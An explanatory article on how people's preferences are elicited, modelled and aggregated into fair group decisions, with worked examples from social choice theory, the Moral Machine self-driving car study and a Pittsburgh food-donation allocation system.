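# Eliciting and Modelling People's Preferences for Fair Group Decisions

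## From people's answers to a fair group decision

Groups often have to settle on one course of action when their members want different things. For example, a city divides a budget, a transplant network decides who gets the next kidney, and a company trains a chatbot that millions of people will use. Software now makes or prepares many of these decisions, and it needs information about each person's preferences before it can combine them. Preference elicitation means asking people questions, or observing their choices, to learn how they rank or value the options. Social choice theory studies the procedures that turn many people's preferences into one result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field began with two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and took its modern form in the twentieth century with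 the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow.

A stakeholder is a person or organisation that a decision affects or that helps to carry it out. The alternatives are the options among which the group must choose, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that turns everyone's preferences into a decision or a ranking. A system that makes hundreds of decisions a day cannot consult everybody on each one, so designers fit a preference model, a formula or program that predicts how a given person would judge alternatives they have not been asked about. In virtual democracy, the models' predictions are used as people's votes. Whether this works depends on how well each model represents its person, and on how the group's decision changes when a model is wrong.

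### Four steps in one courtyard

The work has four steps: elicit, model, aggregate and check. In an invented example, five households share a courtyard. Each spring, contractors offer several improvements and the households jointly pay for one. They are tired of meetings, so they agree to let a program choose.

The program asks each household forty questions to elicit its preferences. In each question, the household chooses the better of two imaginary improvements, each with a price per household and an area of new greenery. The program then models these preferences by estimating how much weight each household gives to price and to greenery. Three households turn out to care mostly about greenery and two mostly about price.

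This spring the households have three real offers: a garden (400 euros per household, 40 square metres of greenery), a lawn (200 euros, 20 square metres) and new paving (100 euros, no greenery). The models predict that the three greenery households rank them garden, lawn, paving, and that the two thrifty households rank them lawn, paving, garden. An aggregation rule turns these five predicted rankings into one choice. Before anyone pays, the households need some evidence that the predictions are right.

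Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human preferences, divides the work slightly differently, into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision. The decision stage covers when a system should override what people say they want. The chapter's main warning is that errors compound. If a system collects less data from some group, it models and serves that group badly, so the group uses the system less and provides even less data. In the chapter's hypothetical case of an AI assistant for scientific reviewers, an initial 10% sampling bias can become a 40% gap in performance after one cycle.

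### What to ask

The households could have answered other kinds of questions. Five formats are common, and they differ in what they bring out.

| Format | What a household does | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Puts all the offers in order | The full order | How strong each preference is | Grows quickly with the list |
| Approval | Ticks every offer it would accept | Where acceptable ends | The order among ticked offers | One yes or no per offer |
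| Score | Gives each offer 0 to 10 | Order and some sense of strength | Whether one household's 7 equals another's | One number per offer, on an unfamiliar scale |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | One piece of the order | Strength, unless a model infers it | Low per question, but many questions |
| Stated rule | Writes "the greenest offer up to 300 euros" | Which features count, and how | Exceptions nobody thought of | High once, then none |

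None of these is simply a more detailed version of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that rankings can't be derived from approvals, or approvals from rankings. For example, a household that ranks the garden first, the lawn second and paving third might accept only the garden, or both the garden and the lawn.

Scores carry the most information per answer, but people find it much easier to compare options than to put numbers on them. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the main reason the field relies on rankings. Scores also give voters a reason to exaggerate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4, and candidate A beats candidate C by an average of 2.6 to 2.4. One voter's honest grades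 are 3 for C and 2 for A. If that voter instead gives C a 4 and A a 1, the averages swap and C wins.

Each pairwise comparison is easy, but ten alternatives make 45 pairs. A perfectly consistent person could sort the ten with roughly half as many answers, but real people are less consistent. Describing alternatives by their features reduces the number of questions needed. Once a program has estimated how a household trades euros against square metres, it can predict the household's answer about a fountain that no contractor has yet proposed. A rule stated by the person also covers future cases, and the person can read it. People may not follow their own rules when faced with a concrete choice, which is a good reason to ask for both rules and comparisons.

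### From answers to a model

Most models of pairwise answers are random utility models. Each alternative has a score plus some random noise, and the person picks the higher total. In the linear version, the score of alternative a is a weighted sum of its features:

u(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₖxₖ(a)

Here the x's are the features and the w's are one person's weights. Price is in hundreds of euros and greenery is in tens of square metres. A greenery household with weights of −0.5 on price and +1 on greenery scores the garden 4 − 2 = 2, the lawn 2 − 1 = 1 and the paving −0.5. A thrifty household with weights of −1.5 and +1 scores them −2, −1 and −1.5.

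The shape of the noise then determines how often the person picks the alternative with the higher score. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, set out the most widely used version. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

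The number β measures how closely answers follow the scores, and a higher β means less noise. With β = 1, a greenery household picks the garden over the lawn 73% of the time, because the scores differ by 1, while a thrifty household picks the lawn over the paving 62% of the time, because its scores differ by only 0.5.

The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the ordinary normal distribution instead:

P(a over b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (σ√2))

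Φ is the share of the area under a standard normal curve that lies below a given value, σ is the spread of the noise on each alternative, and the √2 appears because every comparison involves two noisy scores. With σ = 1, the greenery household picks the garden 76% of the time. If σ is set so that the noise has the same spread as in the Bradley-Terry example, it does so 71% of the time. The two models' predictions seldom differ by much, and the choice between them is usually a matter of convenience. In both, the program finds the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the household's actual answers most probable.

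These formulas assume that the listed features are the ones that matter and that their effects add up. The second assumption fails for a household that refuses to pay more than 300 euros for anything, however green. The formulas also assume that the weights stay the same from the first question to the fortieth, that noise in one answer is independent of noise in the next, and that hard comparisons are no noisier than easy ones with the same difference in score. Under Bradley-Terry and its extension to longer lists, adding a third option never changes the relative odds between the first two. Stanford's chapter objects that this treats any effect of context as a mistake, and that the people whose answers depend most on context are often overworked.

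Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the predicted answers as doubling β. So if one household's fitted weights are twice as large as another's, it may care twice as much or just answer more consistently, and the comparisons provide no way to distinguish the two. Adding up fitted scores across households is therefore risky, and many designers convert the scores into rankings first.

### Borda, majority and their limits

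Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it, and the alternative with the most points wins. In the courtyard example, the garden gets 2 points from each of the three greenery households and none from the two thrifty ones, for a total of 6. The lawn gets 1 point from each greenery household and 2 from each thrifty one, for a total of 7. The paving gets 2 points in total, so the lawn wins.

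Between two alternatives, majority rule chooses the one that more voters prefer. With more than two, it can be applied to each pair, and an alternative that beats every other is the Condorcet winner. The garden beats both the lawn and the paving by three households to two, so it wins under majority rule.

The same five rankings produce two winners under different voting rules, and neither result is an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting methods gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate has the most first places, another wins every head-to-head contest (the Condorcet winner) and a third has the highest Borda score. Scholars still disagree about whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner has the better claim. The argument for majority rule is strong when there are only two alternatives, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that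 it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats voters equally, treats alternatives equally and responds positively when someone changes their vote.

The choice of rule also affects how much a wrong model changes the result. Suppose the program's model of one greenery household gives price a weight of −1.1 instead of −0.5. The garden now scores −0.4 for that household and the lawn −0.2, so its vote goes to the lawn. This error in one of the five models changes the majority winner from the garden to the lawn, while the Borda winner is the lawn either way. Borda's stability here is partly luck, although the researchers who built a voting system for a food charity in Pittsburgh proved a theorem about its robustness to errors of this kind.

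It is natural to look for a rule without such quirks. Arrow proved that there isn't one, at least not for rankings. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), his conditions in plain words are these:

- The rule works for any rankings people might submit.
- Its output is always an ordering, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
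- There is no dictator whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's order of two alternatives depends only on how people order those two.

With three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority fails because it can produce cycles. If one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Borda fails the final condition, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without paving on the courtyard's list, the Borda scores become 3 for the garden and 2 for the lawn, so the garden now wins, although no household has changed its preference between the two.

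Because of Arrow's theorem, a designer has to choose which condition to give up and then guard against the consequences. A Borda system gives power to whoever draws up the list of alternatives, while a majority system needs a plan for cycles. The problem is sometimes smaller because preferences have structure. If everyone has a favourite point on a shared line, such as price, and likes options less the further they are from it, then pairwise majority with an odd number of voters always gives an ordering, with the middle voter's favourite on top. Another option is to have people grade the alternatives. Ranking alternatives by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once these are restated for grades, but only if people share an understanding of what the grades mean. If their thresholds for "good" are very different, a closely related impossibility applies.

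Strategic reporting means stating preferences one does not hold in order to get a better outcome. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, as given in Shah's university lecture *CSC304 L15*, shows that with three or more alternatives, no deterministic rule can be strategyproof, onto and nondictatorial at once. Strategyproof means that no voter gains by misreporting, and onto means that every alternative can win under some set of votes. In the courtyard, suppose one greenery household falsely puts the lawn last. The lawn drops from 7 points to 6 and ties with the garden. If a second household does the same, the garden wins by 6 to 5. Borda knew about this weakness and reportedly answered that his scheme was meant for honest men.

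A designer can respond by limiting the kinds of preferences people may express, by using chance, or by accepting some manipulation and making it difficult. To manipulate the result, a person has to know the rule and roughly how others will vote, which is harder in a large group. Preference models do not remove the problem, because a household that knows its forty answers will train the model representing it has the same reason to distort those answers as it would have to distort a ballot.

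### What "fair" can mean

People may mean quite different things when they call a group decision fair. One of these is equal treatment of voters, which means that the result depends only on the ballots, not on who cast them. If two households swap ballots, the result stays the same. Both Borda and majority rule meet this condition.

Proportionality is a stronger requirement, under which a group with a given share of the voters should get a matching share of influence over the outcome. If the courtyard votes by majority for ten springs and preferences never change, the three greenery households win every vote. The two thrifty households win none, although they make up 40% of the voters and would get their way in about four springs under proportionality. Similarly, Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, report that where cities funded the projects with the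 most votes, a well-organised group could capture a large part of the money.

Freedom from envy applies when each person receives a share of something, and it requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to their own. Protecting the worst off means choosing the outcome in which the worst-off person does best.

The fairness of a procedure, by contrast, does not depend on the result. If two households want the only parking space and draw straws for it, one goes without, but neither has been cheated. Some theorists hold that only a good procedure can justify a collective decision, while others also ask whether the decision was correct.

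These ideals can conflict even in simple cases. Suppose the contractor offers twelve free hours of work on two private terraces. One terrace is in poor condition, at 2 points, and the other is at 10. Each hour of work adds one point to the terrace it is spent on.

| Division of hours | Poor terrace | Good terrace | Does anyone envy the other's hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 8 | 16 | No |
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 12 | Yes, the owner of the good terrace |

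Both owners want as many hours as they can get, so only an equal split is free of envy. But protecting the worst off requires the unequal split, which raises the lowest terrace from 8 points to 12. No algorithm can satisfy both goals, so someone has to choose between them. Protecting the worst off also requires knowing how one person's situation compares with another's, which rankings do not show.

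### What rankings cost

Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it sees only part of what people want. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare that the rule achieves from limited information. Write SW(a) for the sum of everyone's utility from alternative a, and f for the rule's choice:

distortion = the largest possible value of [SW(best alternative) / SW(f)]

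The largest value is taken over all utilities consistent with the rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues give an example with two options, a and b, and 100 voters. Half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, so the rankings give no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the rule picks a. The voters who prefer a may barely care and get a utility of about ½ from each option, while the others may care intensely and get 1 from b and 0 from a. The total utility is then about 25 for a and 75 for b, a ratio of about 3.

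The loss can grow with the number of alternatives, m. Suppose each voter divides one unit of utility among the alternatives, and the rule picks the alternative with the most first places. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of them gives it at least 1/m. Its average utility is at least 1/m², and no alternative can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m². According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can improve on that order of magnitude.

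Borda does worse on this measure. Suppose three voters have the rankings A, B, C, D; C, B, D, A; and D, B, A, C. B wins with a Borda score of 6, while every other alternative scores 4. But each voter might get all their utility from their first choice. B would then be worth nothing to anyone, and the distortion would be unbounded.

The worst case is extreme, and it assumes that people rank perfectly even when they hardly care. Alipour and Goyal drop that assumption. They model voters' rankings with Gumbel noise, as in the random utility model above, and keep utilities between 0 and 1. In a large electorate, Borda's distortion is then at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many alternatives there are. For β = 5, the bound is about 5.1. The noise helps because people who are nearly indifferent split almost evenly, so the size of a majority carries some information about how much people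 care. The bound's reliability depends on how accurate the noise model is.

Asking for a little more information also helps. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding one numerical answer to each voter's ranking reduces the distortion from the order of m² to the order of m. Researchers have done similar analyses of city budget ballots and of the comparisons used to train language models.

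### Checking the model

The usual starting point is held-out accuracy. The program fits a household's model on thirty of its forty answers, predicts the other ten, and calculates the share it gets right. With only ten questions, a model that gets nine right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The average also doesn't show which pairs the model gets wrong. A model can be right about every lopsided pair and wrong about the close ones, such as garden against lawn, which often decide a vote.

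A more basic problem is that held-out answers come from the same questionnaire as the rest. If a household rushed through it, the model will be good at predicting rushed answers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, another chapter of the same textbook, calls the gap between behaviour and preference the inversion problem. In its example, a smart pantry records someone taking Doritos every evening and infers that they want Doritos, when they would rather eat better and are giving in to habit. The pantry's predictions would still be very accurate on held-out data.

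Repeating questions measures response stability, which is how often a person gives their usual answer when asked the same question again. Stability limits how accurately a model can predict people's answers. If a greenery household picks the garden over the lawn 73% of the time, even a model with exactly the right weights will be wrong about that pair 27% of the time. A stable answer is not necessarily a considered one, since a person may misread the question in the same way each time.

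Designers can also compare methods, such as a household's stated rule and its fitted model. One thrifty household wrote that it wanted the greenest offer up to 300 euros. The rule and the model both rank the lawn first among this spring's three offers. But if a contractor offered 60 square metres for 310 euros, the model would score the offer at 1.35, far above the lawn's −1, while the rule would exclude it. This conflict reveals a real problem but doesn't show which method is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove much either if both methods describe the alternatives in the same misleading terms.

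Endorsement is a person's judgment, after seeing a model and its decisions, that the model represents them. It is the only check that gives the person a say. But people can easily approve a model they do not understand, or one that happens to deliver the outcome they hoped for. They may also reject an accurate model because they dislike what it shows about them.

The most practical test seems to be the quality of outcomes, such as whether the households are glad of their lawn a year later. But this test requires a standard of success, which brings back the disagreement over what is fair, and the households cannot compare their lawn with the garden they did not build. A good outcome is also weak evidence that the models behind it are accurate. With the Borda rule, the courtyard gets its lawn even if the program has misjudged one of the greenery households.

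## One model for self-driving cars from 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people how a self-driving car should behave when it cannot avoid killing someone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their partners launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A team that included some of the site's creators used part of these data to fit a preference model for each of 1.3 million people, then combined those models into a single one that a car could consult in a split second.

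### Thirteen dilemmas per session

In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes must either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills one group of characters and spares another, and the visitor clicks the option they prefer. The groups have one to five members, drawn from 20 character types such as a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other 12 are split evenly among six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The site also varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never see the same one twice, and the data can't be used to measure whether a person would answer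 the same dilemma the same way again. Other researchers later measured this for judgments about kidney patients.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. The preference for staying on course was only 6 points.

The respondents were people who chose to visit the site. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues compared the American respondents with census data and reweighted their answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education. The estimates hardly changed, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reweighting assumes that people who visited the site answer like demographically similar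 people who didn't, and it covers only one country. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what a society wants.

### From 14 answers to one set of weights

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built their system in four steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** They took 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each option by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 character types, and how many there are in total.
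2. **Fit a model for each voter.** They used the Thurstone-Mosteller model with a linear score and fitted it by maximum likelihood. Each person's model is then a list of 23 weights, written here as β.
3. **Average the weights.** The summary model's weights are the mean of everyone's: β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.
4. **Apply the summary model.** In a new dilemma, the car scores each available option with β̄ and takes the highest. It does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

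The third step is needed because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million models. The mean is also a reasonable summary in the sense that, among all single models of this type, it gives each option the utility distribution closest to that of the voters' average utility.

The second step is more fragile, because 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights. Usually, many sets of weights would fit all of a person's answers perfectly. In that case the likelihood keeps rising as the weights get larger, so we can learn little about the person from the size of the fitted weights. But size matters in the third step, where a voter whose weights are twice as large counts twice as much in the average. The courtyard households' fitted weights had the same problem.

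### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. In each test, they used the Borda rule to choose among five alternatives, once with the true models and once with the fitted ones, and counted how often the winners matched.

| Simulated voters | Features | Match with 30 comparisons each | Match with 100 comparisons each |
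|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The last row is closest to the Moral Machine in its number of features, but real visitors answered only about half as many questions as the 30 in the table. However, having more voters helps, as the second row shows, because their errors partly cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers to cancel in the same way.

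Averaging cancels out only errors that differ from person to person. If many visitors misread the same icon in the same way, averaging the answers of more than a million people preserves the mistake. Preferences were stronger among people who had opened the written description of a dilemma, so some of the others may not have recognised the characters.

The team could not repeat this test on the real data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new dilemma. Instead, they tested only the averaging step. They sampled rankings from the individual fitted models, found the Borda winner, and compared it with the summary model's choice in 3,000 dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

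These high figures show that the summary model reproduces the fitted models well, but testing how well the fitted models predict people's answers would require held-out data. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few to model a voter accurately. They point to later work that predicted answers better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, which lets each model draw on the whole dataset. The figures also do not show that the method is fair to minorities, because with two options the Borda rule is the same as majority rule.

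### Why the voting rule stops mattering

In the fourth step, the car picks the option with the highest score instead of holding the intended vote. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem based on what they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged.

For example, suppose a summary model gives three options the scores ln 4, ln 2 and 0, with Gumbel noise (the extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists). If the model's probabilities stand for shares of the electorate, the six possible rankings have these shares:

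| A above B | Share | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38.1% | B, A, C | 22.9% |
| A, C, B | 19.0% | B, C, A | 5.7% |
| C, A, B | 9.5% | C, B, A | 4.8% |

A swap-dominates B because the left-hand share is larger in every row. By the theorem, any rule that picks B must also pick A if the rule treats voters equally, treats options equally, and never hurts an option when voters rank it higher.

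To prove this, suppose a rule picked B and not A. In each row, we exchange A and B in the rankings of the extra voters on the left. This only moves B up and A down, so B still wins and A still loses. But the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats options equally must now pick A, a contradiction.

Under both the Thurstone-Mosteller model and the Gumbel version, an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. The highest-scoring option therefore wins or ties for first place under the Borda rule, plurality (most first places), Copeland (most head-to-head wins) and nearly every other familiar rule. With Borda or Copeland, the result is also stable, meaning that removing losing options never changes the winner. In the courtyard example, by contrast, removing the paving changed the Borda winner.

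Majority rule and Borda chose different winners from the courtyard's five rankings, but the rules agree here because averaging has already removed the disagreement among voters. A summary model has only one set of weights, so it can represent an electorate with a single shared opinion plus random noise, but not two camps with opposing views.

Averaging the weights changes the result in the courtyard example. Three households had a weight of −0.5 on price and two had −1.5, so the average is −0.9. All five had a weight of 1 on greenery. With the average weights, the garden scores 0.4, the lawn 0.2 and the paving −0.9. Borda, majority and every other rule the theorem covers now choose the garden, although Borda chose the lawn when applied to the households' own predicted rankings. The choice to average the weights is therefore the one that matters for fairness, and the theorem doesn't show whether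 it is a good one.

### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies that choice in a hypothetical population with a majority and a minority, where all members of a group have the same weights. People report their weights directly, and every report has the same length, so nobody gains influence by scaling up their weights. The dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions.

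Suppose 70 voters care only about saving more lives, and 30 care only about protecting people who cross legally. With one weight for each concern, the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). If everyone is honest, the average is (0.7, 0.3). When the two concerns conflict, the minority gets its way only if the difference in legality is more than about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) times the difference in lives saved, measured on the model's scale.

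To count how often that happens, think of each set of weights as an arrow. The angle between two arrows measures disagreement, from 0° for groups that agree on everything to 180° for groups that agree on nothing. Feffer and colleagues show that

minority's share of disputes won = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

In the example, the average lies 23.2° from the majority and the groups are 90° apart, so the minority wins 26% of disputes, with 30% of the voters. The same formula gives these results for other levels of disagreement:

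| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

When the groups nearly agree, averaging comes close to proportionality. As they disagree more, the minority falls further below its proportional share, and there are also more disputes for it to lose.

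Strategic reporting makes the result much worse. Suppose the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), pretending that it would rather save people who cross illegally. The minority still reports (0, 1). The average is now (0.63, 0), which points exactly where the majority wants it, so the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't do better by changing its report, because its honest report already pulls the average as far as it can.

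Feffer and colleagues prove that, more generally, the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its own. No stable pair exists if the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed. The angle at which this starts is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 125° for a 45% minority. They also argue, less formally, that members of a group don't need to collude, as long as each knows the group sizes and the direction of the average.

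Probably few Moral Machine visitors answered this way, since nothing depended on their answers. The risk would be more serious if a carmaker announced it would use the results.

The honest case may also be milder in these data than the lower rows of the table suggest. Awad and colleagues checked six personal characteristics, including age, gender, income and religiosity, and found that none reversed any of the main preferences. Countries differed more. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. But averages for such broad groups can hide smaller groups with very different views, and about 14 answers per person are too few to find them reliably.

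Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine the weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group setting, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. In the example, the median is (1, 0), so the minority has no influence. The other way is to draw one voter at random and use that person's weights. This gives voters no reason to lie and gives the minority 30% of disputes on average, but it ignores everyone else's views and leaves life-and-death decisions to chance.

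### Giving minorities their share over many decisions

When there are many decisions to share out, a method such as proportional approval voting can achieve proportionality without a lottery. Each voter's first approved decision adds 1 point to the total, the second adds ½, the third ⅓ and so on, and the sequence of decisions with the most points wins. If 70 voters always want one option and 30 always want another, the majority gets seven of ten decisions and the minority gets three.

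Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested this and four other rules that aim for proportionality on the Moral Machine data. Because individual models based on so few answers are inaccurate, they fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and treated each country as a voter. They kept the countries' models separate until a decision had to be made, as a food-donation system in Pittsburgh does with its voters' models.

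Each of the 100 rounds had 100 alternatives, and each country approved only the alternative its model ranked highest. The researchers chose alternatives on which the countries disagreed, because the countries' preferences over random alternatives were very similar. For comparison, they trained a combined model on 100 answers from each country and ran ordinary approval voting, which picks the alternative with the most approvals in each round.

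The combined model and approval voting chose the same alternative in 84% of rounds. Both agreed less often with the five proportional rules, which spread approved decisions more evenly across countries and did better for the countries with the fewest. So although the combined model was trained on equal amounts of data from each country, it behaved much like a majority vote and did not blend the countries' views proportionally. This fits the analysis of averaging, although the combined model was trained on pooled answers, not built by averaging weights.

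The experiment is small, and it uses countries as a crude substitute for people. Luxembourg counts as much as India, and the national models can still miss the views of minorities within a country. The dilemmas were also chosen to bring out disagreement, so the results don't show how much proportional rules would change ordinary decisions. Chandak and colleagues say their results do not justify using such models in practice.

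Proportional approval voting would be hard to use for cars because it requires knowing all the dilemmas in advance. Sequential Phragmén, another of the rules, works one decision at a time and still guarantees representation to groups that agree consistently. But under any rule that takes account of who got their way in earlier decisions, two identical accidents could end differently. That may be acceptable for a committee choosing annual grants, but it would be hard to explain to a victim's family. These rules also don't solve the problem of strategic reporting, because no proportional rule in this setting can be strategyproof.

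### Do the dilemmas show what people want from cars?

All of these methods assume that people's answers reflect their preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the dilemmas create preferences for unequal treatment by leaving people no way to ask for equality. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between a car that saves men and one that saves women, 87.7% chose to save women. But when another group could also choose to "treat the lives of" men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

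In a second study, the extra option stated that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considers personal features.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray that hypothetical choices are the only evidence available if society wants to settle the rules before the cars reach the market. They also say that the wording of the equality option matters. In the first survey, it was the only option that did not mention killing. In the second, which had more balanced wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They add that respondents who wanted the car to ignore age could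 have ignored it in their own answers, and if millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference for the young. But they concede that nobody could state a wish for equality directly.

Their best evidence comes from a page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas. It had nine sliders, one for each preference, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The weak preferences stayed weak, and equal treatment was the most common answer for them. Social status was the only clear conflict. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

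The sliders are a stronger check than the dilemmas alone because they let people see and correct an estimate of their own preferences. But each slider started at that estimate, which may have anchored the answers. About 80% of participants in the first survey wanted equal treatment regardless of age, while the slider settings still favoured the young. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission for automated driving had already rejected any distinction by age or other personal features.

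The summary model cannot resolve such conflicts because it learned only from the dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using gender and profession to decide who lives is contentious, and they leave adding ethical and legal principles to future work. Without such principles, their model would probably favour an executive over a homeless person, even though the same visitors said, when asked directly, that the car should treat the two equally.

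## Stakeholder models that vote on food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity that finds takers for surplus food from shops, schools and caterers. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, one dispatcher places more than 100 donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) report in *WeBuildAI* that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, because dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient.

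The charity wanted software that would spread the food more fairly and save its dispatchers time. Lee and colleagues designed it as a virtual democracy, with 23 preference models of people involved in the service. For each donation, the models rank all the eligible recipients and vote. This takes about five seconds, which is too slow for a car in an emergency but acceptable for a food donation. The models therefore stay separate until the vote, and the choice of aggregation rule matters again.

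### Who took part

The main conflict was between equity (giving food to recipients in greater need) and efficiency (keeping trips short). Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending each donation to the nearest recipient would favour wealthier neighbourhoods. But longer trips take up volunteers' time and make it harder to find drivers.

The researchers worked with four groups of stakeholders: three employees, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, according to *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Procaccia, 2026). One volunteer model belonged to a couple, so the 23 models represented 24 people. The three employees were the charity's whole matching staff. The other participants had answered an email sent to the charity's contacts. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who filled in a demographic survey had at least a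 bachelor's degree.

The clients who eat the donated food had no model of their own, so staff of the recipient organisations stood in for them. Lee and colleagues give two main reasons. Clients usually don't know where the food comes from, so they lack the experience to weigh the effects on drivers and donors. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons.

The second reason is a practical obstacle, but the first is weaker. Clients may know nothing about dispatching, but they know what it is like to live far from a grocery store, which the system had to weigh. Recipient staff are also imperfect substitutes, because their organisations compete with each other for the same food. The 2020 workshop paper *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* objects more broadly to this kind of design. Using the assignment of students to schools as its example, it argues that satisfying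 individual preferences over scarce resources can hold back progress towards distributive justice. In Pittsburgh, participants could say which pantry should get a carload of food, but their models could not capture their views on whether the charity should look for more donors in poor neighbourhoods.

### Eight factors and two models per person

The models describe each possible match by eight factors. The researchers chose these from Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, an earlier study of what the charity's stakeholders considered fair. They selected the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

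| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Minutes from donor to recipient |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month |
| Food access | How easily people in the neighbourhood can get fresh, healthy food |
| Income level | Median household income in the neighbourhood |
| Poverty rate | Share of the neighbourhood below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | Weeks since the recipient last got food from the charity |
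| Total donations | Donations received in the past three months |
| Donation type | Common (bread, produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared food) |

They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led participants to guess at clients' race, gender or age.

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons, choosing which of two imaginary recipients with random values for the factors should get the donation. The researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model with a linear score, as in the self-driving car project. They also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but the linear model predicted best and was the easiest to explain. Its score represents how much good a participant thinks a donation would do, not how much the participant would personally gain.

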